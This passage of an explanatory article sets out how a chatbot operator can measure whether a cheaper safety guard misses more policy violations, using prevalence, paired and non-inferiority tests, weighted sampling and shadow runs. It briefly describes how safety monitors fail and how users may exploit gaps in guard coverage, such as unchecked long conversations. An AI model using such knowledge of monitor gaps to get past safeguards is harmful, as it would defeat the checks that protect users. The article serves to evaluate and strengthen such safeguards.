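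Evidence from another field suggests that the conversion works well when the two rates are known. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) tested a detector on three datasets linked to US economic announcements. Its precision was 100% and 91% on two datasets that consisted mostly or entirely of true cases, but 18.3% on a third where only 10.5% of cases were true. Using the recall for the third dataset, the formula predicted a precision of 17.7%. Simply averaging the precision from the first two would have given an estimate of 95.5%.

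For guards, converting benchmark error rates into expected errors in real traffic is less certain because test items also differ from that traffic in difficulty. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* warns that deliberately difficult harmless items can exaggerate false alarms, and recommends measuring the false-positive rate on the service's own harmless traffic. Benchmark recall can also mislead, because a guard that catches 95% of blatant requests in a benchmark may catch far fewer of the violations that a well-trained chatbot produces.

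### A benchmark that averages three different tests

Artificial Analysis's June 2026 benchmark shows how these choices affect a published ranking. Each guard classified 7,232 prompts: 1,699 from WildGuard's test set, 5,083 from ToxicChat and 450 from XSTest. Artificial Analysis calls the analysis independent, but some of the guards it tested came from its partner, NVIDIA.

The main score is the equally weighted average of the F1 scores on the three datasets. This stops ToxicChat, which supplies 70% of the prompts, from dominating the result. But ToxicChat is also the only dataset sampled to match real use, and it counts for just a third of the score. One XSTest prompt has about eleven times the weight of one ToxicChat prompt. XSTest consists of 250 safe prompts with alarming words and 200 unsafe ones, all written by hand, so missing six more unsafe prompts lowers recall on XSTest by three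 points.

On this test, the two guards in the example would have average F1 scores of 95.0 and 93.4. A third guard that kept 95% recall but wrongly flagged 2% of safe prompts would average 92.8, ranking below the second guard, which misses 60% more violations. Most of the third guard's loss would come from ToxicChat, where safe prompts outnumber toxic ones by thirteen to one. An operator who cares mainly about missed violations could easily choose the wrong guard from such a ranking.

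Artificial Analysis reduces this risk by reporting recall and specificity separately. It advises operators of clinical or child-safety tools to favour recall, and suggests that social platforms and creative tools can tolerate a few misses. It also considers recall on the harms specific to a product more important than overall F1.

The benchmark can't show how many violating outputs a cheaper guard would miss, because Artificial Analysis didn't test the guards on answers. In TRACE, the smaller YuFeng-XGuard matched the larger one on prompts but scored 4.5 points lower on answers, so leaving answers out could hide a real loss.

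### How many real outputs break a policy

OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) gives detailed estimates for ChatGPT. A language model graded the final answers in about 700,000 conversations with GPT-5.4 from March 2026. The table shows some of the estimated rates and the number of misses each would cause in a service with 100 million outputs a day.

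| Policy | Violations per 100,000 answers | Missed per day at 95% recall | Missed per day at 92% recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 110.2 | 5,510 | 8,816 |
| Harassment | 63.4 | 3,170 | 5,072 |
| Hate | 39.0 | 1,950 | 3,120 |
| Extremism | 4.6 | 230 | 368 |
| Self-harm | 3.7 | 185 | 296 |
| Sum of all 11 content policies | 311.5 | 15,575 | 24,920 |

One answer can break several policies, so the sum, 0.31%, may count some answers more than once. The share of answers that break at least one policy must be between 0.11%, the rate for sexual content alone, and 0.31%. The 0.1% in the example is therefore reasonable for a large general chatbot, and perhaps a little low.

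The estimates depend on the grader's accuracy, and small error rates add up for a grader as they do for a guard. If the grader wrongly flagged one acceptable answer in 2,000, it would add about 50 violations per 100,000 to each policy's figure, enough to account for most of the harassment rate. The low rates for self-harm and extremism suggest that the grader errs far less often on those subjects, but harassment may be harder to judge. Williams and colleagues used graders that OpenAI had already validated, and acknowledge that these graders may be imperfect.

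The sample also leaves out business accounts, the coding product Codex, access through OpenAI's programming interface, conversations with attached files, and users who had opted out of sharing their data for training. People with something to hide may be more likely to opt out, which would make the true rates higher.

Prevalence can change faster than a guard's recall. The rate of hateful answers rose from 17.8 per 100,000 with GPT-5.2 to 39.0 with GPT-5.4. A guard with constant recall would have missed more than twice as many hateful answers with the newer model, a larger increase than a drop in recall from 95% to 92% would cause. For many policies, the rate varied more from week to week with one model than between successive models. An operator who counts only missed violations might therefore blame a new guard for an increase that came from the chatbot or its users.

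Later figures are lower for some policies. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI forecast 8.6 harassment violations per 100,000 answers and a rate of 0.07% for sexual content. It had changed its forecasting method by then, which may explain part of the fall in harassment.

The same system card reports that GPT-5.6 Sol produced disallowed sexual content in 5.2% of cases in a test built from conversations that earlier models had handled badly. That is about 75 times the rate forecast for ordinary use, and OpenAI warns that error rates on this test don't represent average traffic.

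Operators that don't know their own violation rate can estimate it roughly from public conversations. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, had OpenAI's models write new answers to about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The failure rates in these answers were within a factor of about three of the real ones on average. The method was much less accurate for failures linked to agents that use tools. It would also be of little use for a specialised product, such as a ride-booking assistant, whose rules and users differ from those of a general chatbot. The operator of such a product would have to label a sample of its own traffic, and the sample must be large if violations are rare.

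### When a cheaper guard can check more traffic

The comparison so far assumes that the operator can afford to run either guard on everything. If not, a cheaper guard may catch more violations by checking traffic that would otherwise go unchecked:

**violations caught = all violations × share that the guard checks × recall**

In the example, the cheaper guard checks all traffic and catches 92,000 violations. The expensive guard catches 95,000 if it also checks all traffic, but only 85,500 if it checks 90% and 47,500 if it checks half. The cheaper guard catches more whenever the expensive guard checks less than 96.8% of traffic (92 / 95). These figures assume that violations are equally common in checked and unchecked traffic.

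If the budget is fixed, even a small difference in price can determine which guard catches more violations. Suppose an operator can just afford to run the cheaper guard on all its traffic. A guard that costs 10% more per check would cover 91% of traffic for the same money and catch about 86,400 violations. The more expensive guard would match the cheaper one's catch only if it cost at most 3.3% more per check.

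Coverage also depends on which content the operator checks. An operator that can afford an expensive guard only for prompts might use a cheaper one for both prompts and answers.

Coverage varies between systems. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI scans "certain conversations" to block unsafe outputs in real time. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company monitors all of Astra's external tool use despite the cost. These systems look for different problems, but the second shows that a developer will sometimes pay for full coverage even when the method is expensive.

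The break-even point changes if the operator can predict where violations will occur. Suppose 40% of the traffic contains 98% of the violations. An expensive guard that checks only this part catches 93,100, more than the cheaper guard catches by checking everything. Cascades rely on this idea. But a fixed gap in coverage is risky when people are trying to evade the guard. If an operator never checks very long conversations, for example, users may learn to make violating requests there, which would raise the share of violations in unchecked traffic.

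Wider coverage also brings more false alarms. At a false-positive rate of 1%, checking all of the traffic instead of half doubles the number of wrongly flagged outputs from 499,500 to 999,000. If the operator raises the threshold in response, the guard will miss more harmful outputs, which offsets part of the gain from wider coverage. In the example, the cheaper guard checking all traffic would still catch more harmful outputs than the expensive guard checking half of it, as long as the cheaper guard's recall stayed above 47.5%.

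The argument that a cheaper guard can check more outputs doesn't apply to an operator who already checks everything with the expensive one. Switching would save that operator money but let through 3,000 more violations a day, unless the operator spent the savings on other checks that caught at least as many.

### Why the number of misses doesn't measure harm

When an input guard flags a dangerous request, it may not prevent any harm, because the main model might have refused the request anyway. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) reports results for one set of 647 harmful requests, of which the main model refused 307 and answered 340. Llama Guard 3 flagged 26% of the requests that the model refused but only 4% of those it answered. About 85% of its correct flags were therefore on requests that the model would have refused without a guard.

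Two input guards with the same recall could thus prevent very different amounts of harm. The additional requests that a smaller guard misses might be mainly blatant ones that the chatbot reliably refuses, which would matter little, or they might include subtle ones that the chatbot answers. This is less of a problem for an output guard if the operator counts only harmful answers, not refusals, as violations.

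Some violations are also more common than others. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) proposes multiplying a model's failure rate for each type of harm by how often that type occurs in real conversations. Similarly, multiplying a guard's miss rate for each policy by how often that policy is violated would give a better estimate of how many violations get through than a benchmark average.

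But weighting by frequency alone can nearly hide a serious failure. At the rates Williams and colleagues report, self-harm accounts for about 1.2% of the violations in the 11 policies. If a cheaper guard missed all of them and matched the old guard on everything else, overall recall would fall by only about one point, but the service would let through 3,700 self-harm violations a day instead of 185.

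An operator can allow for this by giving serious violations more weight. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes a scale OpenAI uses to grade its models' answers. A reasoning model rates the potential harm of each answer as negligible, low, moderate or high, based on its severity and likelihood. An operator could use the same scale to grade the violations a guard misses.

Suppose that 1,000 of the 100,000 daily violations are severe, and that the two guards miss different kinds.

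| Invented example | Severe violations missed | Other violations missed | Total missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard with 95% recall | 100 | 4,900 | 5,000 |
| Guard with 92% recall | 10 | 7,990 | 8,000 |

If one severe violation does as much harm as 100 others, the guard with 95% recall lets through 14,900 units of harm, compared with 8,990 for the other guard. If the ratio is 10, the guard with 95% recall lets through less harm, 5,900 units compared with 8,090. The two guards let through equal harm at a ratio of about 34. The operator has to choose the ratio, and people may reasonably disagree about it, but an operator who only counts violations is also choosing a ratio, because a count treats every violation as equally harmful.

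A cheaper guard's misses are less worrying than their number suggests if most of them are mild violations. Severe violations are often easier to detect, but the evidence is mixed. *BingoGuard* (2025) tested guards on harmful answers at four levels of severity and found that detection generally improved as severity increased. But WildGuard, Llama Guard 2 and Llama Guard 3 did best at the third level and worse at the fourth, the most severe.

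## How to test whether a cheaper guard misses more

The published comparisons mostly used other products' content, and many let each guard run at a different threshold. To find out what a cheaper guard would miss, an operator has to compare it with the current guard on the operator's own content and under the operator's own rules. In a sound test, both guards judge the same items, their thresholds are set so that they wrongly flag the same share of acceptable items, and neither guard supplies the labels used to score them. Suppose the current guard has 95% recall and the cheaper one has 92%, but the operator doesn't know this yet.

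### Matching the false-positive rates

The operator first runs each guard on a large set of acceptable items and sets its threshold so that it flags, say, 1% of them. The share of violations a guard catches can depend heavily on this setting. In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on GuardReasoner's data. When the model wrote out its reasoning, it caught 76.9% of violating items at its default threshold but wrongly flagged 15.3% of acceptable ones. At a false-positive rate of 1%, it caught only 13.8% with reasoning and 40.0% without. Reasoning gave higher overall accuracy, so an operator who chose by accuracy would have picked the version that caught about a third as many violations at that rate.

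The acceptable items should come from the operator's own traffic, because guards with equal false-positive rates on one kind of text can differ on another. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* set two retrained guards to flag 1% of ordinary WildChat conversations. Their recall was 89% and 88%, but on XSTest's harmless prompts with alarming words, one guard flagged 9.4% and the other 4.8%. *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (2026) similarly found that, for models that judge images with text, a threshold chosen on one dataset was unreliable on others. Resetting it on harmless items from the new dataset brought the false-positive rate close to its target.

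The set also has to be large. If a guard flags 1% of 10,000 acceptable items, the 95% confidence interval for its true rate runs from about 0.8% to 1.2%. With 1,000 items, it runs from about 0.5% to 1.8%.

The operator should set the thresholds on one set of items and measure recall on another. The developer's report *Gate AI* (2026) compares a security product with its rivals by adjusting the product's threshold to match each rival's published false-positive rate. It acknowledges that choosing thresholds on the test items slightly overstates the product's scores. If one guard outputs only a label and has no threshold, the operator can measure that guard's false-positive rate and set the other guard's threshold to match it.

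A shorter policy also needs a new threshold, even if the model stays the same. *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification* (2026) tested differently worded prompts on Qwen3-VL-8B, a general model for images and text. The error rate was 27.7% with one prompt and 35.7% with another, but the model's scores separated safe from unsafe items almost equally well with both. On a measure that doesn't depend on the threshold, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the two prompts scored 0.779 and 0.761. Much of the extra error therefore probably came from scores shifting relative to a fixed threshold.

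### Changing the model and the policy separately

An operator who plans to use a smaller model and a shorter policy should test all four combinations of the larger and smaller models with the longer and shorter policies, because the loss from making both changes may differ from the sum of the losses from making each change alone.

| Recall, invented example | 5,000-token policy | 500-token policy |
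|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 95% | 94% |
| 1 billion parameters | 93% | 89% |

Here the shorter policy alone lowers recall by one point and the smaller model alone lowers it by two. If the losses added, the cheapest setup would have 92% recall, but it has 89%. This could happen if the large model fills gaps in the short policy with general knowledge that the small model lacks. In other cases, the combined loss could be smaller than the sum, since a small model that handles long instructions poorly might do better with the short policy.

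The labels must follow the full policy in all four setups. If the operator deletes a rule from both the guard's prompt and the labellers' instructions, the test will not count missed violations of that rule.

Measuring whether the losses add up takes more items than measuring either loss alone, because it combines random error from four recall figures instead of two. The operator should also decide in advance which comparison matters most. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026) recommends either doing this or adjusting the statistics for the number of comparisons. An operator who tries 20 short policies and keeps the best should retest it on new items, because some of its lead is probably luck.

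### Counting the violations that only one guard catches

Suppose both guards judge the same 1,000 violating outputs.

| | New guard catches | New guard misses |
|---|---|---|
| **Old guard catches** | 900 | 50 |
| **Old guard misses** | 20 | 30 |

The guards agree on 930 outputs, which affect both recalls equally. The whole three-point difference comes from the 70 disagreements. McNemar's test asks whether chance could explain how they split. If the guards had equal recall, each disagreement would be as likely to favour one guard as the other, like a coin toss. With b outputs caught only by the old guard and c caught only by the new one, the test statistic is

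**(b − c)² / (b + c) = (50 − 20)² / 70 ≈ 12.9**

A split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 3 times in 10,000. If the operator had measured the same two recalls on separate samples of 1,000 outputs, it would be about 60 times in 10,000. Separate samples add a source of error because one guard may happen to get harder items.

Planners usually aim for 80% power, which means that the test would detect a real loss of the expected size four times out of five. To detect a fall from 95% to 92% with separate samples, at the usual 5% significance level, the operator needs about 1,055 violating items per guard. For a paired test, a dental study protocol, *Evaluation of different methods for the diagnosis of primary caries lesions*, gives a formula that becomes

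**n = (1.96 × √d + 0.84 × √(d − δ²))² / δ²**

where d is the share of violating items on which the guards disagree and δ is the difference in recall. If 5% are caught only by the old guard and 2% only by the new one, d is 0.07, δ is 0.03 and n is about 610. The operator labels 610 violating items instead of 2,110.

A paired test needs fewer items when the guards disagree less often. *Blinded sample size re-estimation in a comparative diagnostic accuracy study* gives the range of disagreement that planners can expect. With recalls of 95% and 92%, the lowest rate is 3%, when the new guard catches nothing that the old one misses. The rate is about 12% if the guards' errors are unrelated. The test needs about 260 items at 3% disagreement and 1,060 at 12%. An operator can estimate the rate from a small first batch and adjust the sample size. Counting disagreements without checking which guard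 was right avoids the temptation to stop as soon as the result looks good.

*The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* found that the exact version of the test needs noticeably more items than the formula above or a variant called mid-p to reach the same power.

All these numbers are valid only if the items are independent. Violations often aren't, because one persistent user can produce dozens of similar ones. Suppose 1,000 violating outputs come from 50 users with 20 each, and results for the same user have a correlation of 0.2. The standard correction divides the sample size by 1 + 19 × 0.2, or 4.8, so the 1,000 outputs are about as informative as 210 independent ones. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) develops a version of the paired comparison that accounts for such clusters.

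### Why "no significant difference" doesn't show equality

A small enough test would show no significant difference between almost any two guards. If the operator had only 100 violating outputs, the old guard might catch 95 and the new one 92, with disagreements split five to two. McNemar's test would give a p-value of about 0.45, far from significant. But the 95% confidence interval for the change in catch rate would run from a two-point gain to an eight-point loss, so the new guard might be just as good or might miss more than twice as many violations.

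A non-inferiority test starts from the assumption that the new method is worse by more than a set margin, and the data have to rule this out (*Suitability Filter*, 2025). The operator fixes this margin, the largest loss it would accept, before seeing any results. It then calculates a confidence interval for the loss and checks that the upper end is below the margin. A 90% interval corresponds to a one-sided test at the 5% level. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) uses a stricter 95% interval. Its definition of an efficiency gain also suits this decision, because it requires the new method to be non-inferior and to use clearly less of some resource, such as computing time.

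| Interval for the loss in recall, in points | Conclusion with a 1-point margin |
|---|---|
| −0.4 to 0.6 | The new guard is non-inferior |
| 0.2 to 0.8 | It catches less, but the loss is acceptable |
| −1.5 to 2.5 | The test is too small to decide |
| 1.2 to 3.4 | The loss is larger than the operator accepts |

At 80% power and a one-sided 5% level, the number of violating items needed is roughly

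**n = 6.18 × (d − δ²) / (margin − δ)²**

The table assumes that the guards disagree on 4% of violating items.

| Margin | Guards equally good | New guard 0.5 points worse |
|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 275 | 400 |
| 2 points | 620 | 1,100 |
| 1 point | 2,470 | 9,900 |

Even if the two guards are equally good, showing that the new one is less than one point worse takes about four times as many items as detecting a three-point loss. If the new guard is actually half a point worse, which is still within the one-point limit, the number of items needed quadruples again.

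The operator should choose the margin by working out how many extra misses it would allow. With 100,000 violations a day, a one-point margin allows up to 1,000 more misses a day. Margins from other fields can be much too loose. The breast cancer study *Evaluation of single-view contrast-enhanced mammography as novel reading strategy* accepted a loss of up to ten points in sensitivity (the medical term for recall) from using fewer images, and calculated a required sample of 112 malignant cases. For a guard with 95% recall, a ten-point loss would triple the misses, from 5% to 15% of violations.

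*MemStrata* (2026) reports a pass and a failure on a non-inferiority test, though for a question-answering system and not a guard. Its developers replaced the language model that writes the answers, kept everything else the same and set a margin of three percentage points in advance. One replacement passed, answering 462 of 500 questions correctly against the original's 463. Another answered 240 of 269 correctly against the original's 246. Only the replacement was right on 9 of those questions, and only the original on 15. That difference isn't statistically significant (p is about 0.31), but this doesn't show that the models are equal. The second replacement failed because the data were compatible with a loss of up to 5.4 points, which is more than the margin allowed.

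The operator should also check the false-positive rates on the test items, because matching them on other items is never perfect. *Efficient Noninferiority Testing Procedures for Simultaneously Assessing Sensitivity and Specificity* describes how to test both error rates together. A good guard is less likely to pass two tests than one. If each test has 80% power and the results are independent, it will pass both only 64% of the time.

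### Finding enough violations in real traffic

If 0.1% of outputs are violations, a random sample would need over a million labelled outputs to contain 1,055 violations. An operator can label fewer outputs by first running both guards on a large pool. Suppose the pool has a million outputs and each guard has a false-positive rate of 1%.

| Verdicts, invented example | Outputs | Violations among them |
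|---|---|---|
| Both guards flag | 6,900 | 900 |
| Only the old guard flags | 4,040 | 50 |
| Only the new guard flags | 4,010 | 20 |
| Neither guard flags | 985,050 | 30 |

McNemar's test uses only the disagreements, so people could label only the 8,050 outputs that one guard flags and the other doesn't. They would find that the new guard catches 30 fewer violations. To get the 610 violations for the paired test, the operator would run both guards on about 610,000 outputs, but people would label only about 4,900 of them. *BRIDGE* (2026), a study of how to approve updates to medical models, lists this among existing methods as "disagreement labelling".

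But the disagreements don't reveal either guard's recall. If the last row contained 530 violations instead of 30, the old guard's recall would be 63%, not 95%, and the new guard would still catch 30 fewer. The operator would know that the guards differ little, but not that both miss more than a third of violations. Shared misses are especially likely when a developer has trained the small guard on the large one's verdicts. To find them, the operator has to label some of the outputs that both guards pass.

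Stratified sampling reduces the amount of labelling needed. The operator divides the traffic into groups, labels a different share of each, and weights each labelled item by the number of items it represents. If people label one in ten of the outputs that both guards flag, each violation they find there counts as ten. *Effectiveness of VIA, Pap, and HPV DNA Testing* weighted results this way in a cervical cancer study of 2,331 women, grouped by the eight possible combinations of three test results.

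Without the weights, the results can be badly wrong. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies* gives the example of 500 patients who have a scan. Doctors take biopsies from 75 of the 100 with abnormal scans and find cancer in 50. They also take biopsies from 40 of the 400 with normal scans and find cancer in 5. Among the biopsied patients alone, the scan detected 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%. But only one in ten patients with normal scans had a biopsy, so each cancer found in that group represents ten. Each cancer found in the abnormal group represents one and a third, which makes the weighted sensitivity about 57%. An operator makes the same mistake if its reviewers check mostly flagged outputs and it doesn't weight the results.

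The work also shows that such corrections perform poorly when there are few false negatives, as is usual with guards. If people label one in a hundred of the outputs that neither guard flags, they will probably find no violations, and a single one would count as a hundred. If they find none in about 9,850 outputs, there could still be about 300 among the full 985,050, at 95% confidence. The old guard's recall could then be from 75% to 98%, even if the operator knows the other three rows exactly. The loss in recall from switching would be much more certain, between 2.4 and 3.1 percentage points.

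A third model's scores can show where missed violations are likely, so that people can label more outputs there. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, simulated this with 1.7 million online comments and a keyword filter. The filter classified nearly 95% of comments correctly but caught only 33% of the toxic ones. To estimate how many it missed, they grouped the comments the filter hadn't flagged by a classifier's score, labelled a few in each group, then labelled more in the groups whose labels varied most. The best version needed up to 50% fewer labels than random sampling. A poor classifier makes the method less efficient but doesn't bias the result, because people supply the final labels.

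Violations made up 4.1% of the comments that passed the filter, so they were far more common than in the example. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes Pinterest's method for rarer cases, a daily sample in which an item's chance of selection depends on its number of views and a risk score. These samples contained 6 to 11 times as many violations as samples based on views alone. Every item keeps some chance of selection, so low-scoring violations can still appear. Favouring risky items too heavily makes the estimate less precise, because the few low-scoring violations in the sample then get very large weights. In a simulation, a very strong preference for risky items made the confidence interval 2.9 times as wide as a moderate preference did.

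Pinterest uses the sample to measure how often people see violations, but an operator could run both guards on a sample drawn the same way to compare how many violations each misses. Even if this method cut the labeling tenfold, the operator in the example would still have about 105,000 outputs to label. An operator with a smaller budget can measure recall on a collection of known violations and use real traffic only to measure the false-positive rate and find where the guards disagree. The recall figures then depend on how closely the collection resembles the violations in the operator's traffic.

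### How wrong labels hide a loss

Dobi and colleagues point out that when 0.1% of items are violations, a labeller that wrongly flags 0.1% of acceptable items produces about as many false violations as real ones.

These errors also make a cheaper guard look closer to the old one than it is. Suppose the labeller finds all 1,000 real violations in the pool but also labels 999 acceptable outputs as violations. Both guards correctly allow nearly all of those 999 outputs, and the test counts each one allowed as a miss. The old guard's measured recall falls to about 48% and the cheaper guard's to 46.5%. The measured loss is then 1.5 points instead of 3, which makes a non-inferiority test with a fixed margin easier to pass.

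A standard correction can recover the true number of violations from the measured one:

**true prevalence = (measured prevalence − f) / (r − f)**

Here f is the labeller's false-positive rate and r is its recall. The correction is only as accurate as the estimate of f. If the measured prevalence is 0.2% and r is 100%, the true figure is 0.10% when f is 0.1% and 0.15% when f is 0.05%. It is simpler to have people recheck every item the labeller marks as a violation, about 2,000 in the example. Pinterest labels its samples with a language model, but before it launches a measurement, it compares the model's labels with the majority votes of three people. It continues to send random items to people after launch.

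If operators use the old guard's verdicts as the correct labels to save on labeling, the test measures how closely the new guard matches the old one. The old guard has perfect recall by definition, and every difference counts as an error by the new guard, including the 20 violations that only it catches. The 30 violations that both miss count as correct verdicts. *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies* found that an imperfect reference strongly biased the estimated difference between two medical tests only when one test's errors were closely related to the reference's and the other's weren't. Using the old guard as the reference is the extreme case, because its errors are the reference's errors. The bias is milder when the labels come from a language model in the same family as one of the guards.

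People can be biased too if they know which guard flagged an item. The operator should hide the guards' verdicts from them and mix other outputs in with the ones the guards disagreed on.

### Testing the slices where losses are likely

The operator should also compare the guards on each slice of the test data, since an average can hide a large loss on one of them. *GUARDSET-X* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 guards on rules from different fields. The table gives F1 and then recall for two families.

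| Guard | Finance | Law | Code | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, 1 billion | 46.9 / 44.6 | 48.1 / 46.8 | 50.0 / 52.0 | 51.8 / 53.3 |
| Llama Guard 3, 8 billion | 49.6 / 49.0 | 44.2 / 49.2 | 13.8 / 7.5 | 81.6 / 69.8 |
| Granite Guardian, 3 billion | 90.4 / 86.0 | 80.2 / 74.3 | 63.8 / 54.6 | 85.0 / 90.0 |
| Granite Guardian, 5 billion | 85.0 / 74.3 | 66.8 / 50.7 | 64.0 / 50.9 | 87.7 / 89.5 |

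The smaller Llama Guard 3 scores 30 F1 points lower than the larger one on cybersecurity and 36 points higher on code. The higher score on code doesn't show better detection, because the smaller model's recall and F1 imply that only about 48% of its flags there were correct. A guard would get roughly the same result by flagging at random if half the items were unsafe. The larger model flagged very little code, but about 86% of those flags were correct. Kang and colleagues didn't match the false-positive rates, so their table doesn't show which size detects more in either family.

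Google DeepMind's test of probes is a better example for an operator to follow. Kramár and colleagues measured nine error rates separately, four for false alarms and five for missed attacks. They kept long attacks, existing jailbreaks and automatically generated attacks out of the data used for training and for setting thresholds, so the results show how each guard handles kinds of attack its developers hadn't prepared it for.

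Each slice needs its own sample. To detect a three-point loss in each of ten languages, the operator needs about 6,100 violating items instead of 610. Small samples can still rule out a very high miss rate. If a guard catches all of 60 self-harm violations, its true miss rate is probably below 5% (the 95% limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of items).

Testing many slices also produces false alarms. If the guards are equally good in 20 slices and the operator tests each at the 5% level, there is about a 64% chance that at least one will show a significant difference, assuming the results are independent. The operator should name the few slices that matter most before testing and set a margin for each. It can treat a surprising result elsewhere as a reason to collect more data.

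### Running the new guard beside the old one

Before switching, an operator can run the new guard on live traffic without letting it block anything, which engineers call a shadow deployment. The old guard continues to protect users while the operator records both guards' verdicts, response times and costs. Both guards check the same outputs, so a change in users' behaviour affects them equally. If the operator instead compared flags before and after a switch, a change in the number of violations could be mistaken for a difference between the guards.

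The operator pays for two guards during the run but can limit the cost by sending only a random share of traffic to the new one. The operator should also store complete answers, because if the old guard stops an answer halfway, the new guard may never receive the sentence it would have flagged.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues ran Anthropic's final cascade this way for a month, from December 2025 to January 2026. Anthropic had measured its original classifiers' effect on refusals with a sample of 5,000 conversations. An increase of 0.38 percentage points in that sample is 19 conversations, so a month of live traffic gives a far more precise figure.

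A shadow run can measure recall only if someone labels a sample of the traffic. Anthropic's final cascade refused a smaller share of traffic than its oldest system, but fewer false alarms, more misses or a change in traffic could each have caused this. Anthropic relied on its paid testers to check detection. There is no well-known published measurement of how many violations a service missed before and after it switched to a cheaper guard, though operators may have private figures.

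A shadow run also can't show how users will react to the new guard. Users who search for gaps have adapted to the old guard, and they will find the new one's gaps only after it starts blocking. The operator should have testers attack the new guard, and keep labeling a sample of passed outputs after the switch.

### Results that show a loss and results that only seem to

| Result | Does it show that the new guard misses more? |
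|---|---|
| At equal false-positive rates, the interval for the loss in recall is entirely above zero | Yes, for the kinds of item in the test |
| Among outputs that only one guard flags, people find more violations that the new guard passed | Yes, if the split is too uneven for chance |
| Recall falls in a slice that the operator chose in advance, and again on new items | Yes, for that slice |
| Recall falls at the default thresholds | No, the new guard may only be less strict |
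| The new guard flags fewer outputs after the switch | No, false alarms or violations may have become rarer |
| F1 on real traffic falls | No, extra false alarms can cause this on their own |
| The new guard often disagrees with the old one | No, it may be correcting the old guard's mistakes |

Label conventions can create the same false impression. Counting Qwen3Guard's "controversial" answers as safe instead of unsafe cut its measured recall from 84% to 47%.

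A calculation error can also make a guard look faulty. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) rechecked the published error rates of 21 simple classifiers for AI agents. One had a reported false-positive rate of 50% at a threshold of 0.5, but a direct count showed that it wrongly flagged only 23 of 1,500 acceptable items, or 1.5%. The original software had estimated the rate by interpolating between the rates at two other thresholds instead of counting at the one in use. Direct counting changed the false-positive rate for 19 of the 21 classifiers. An operator who matched two guards on rates calculated this way could set one guard's threshold far too high and then blame the model for the violations it missed.
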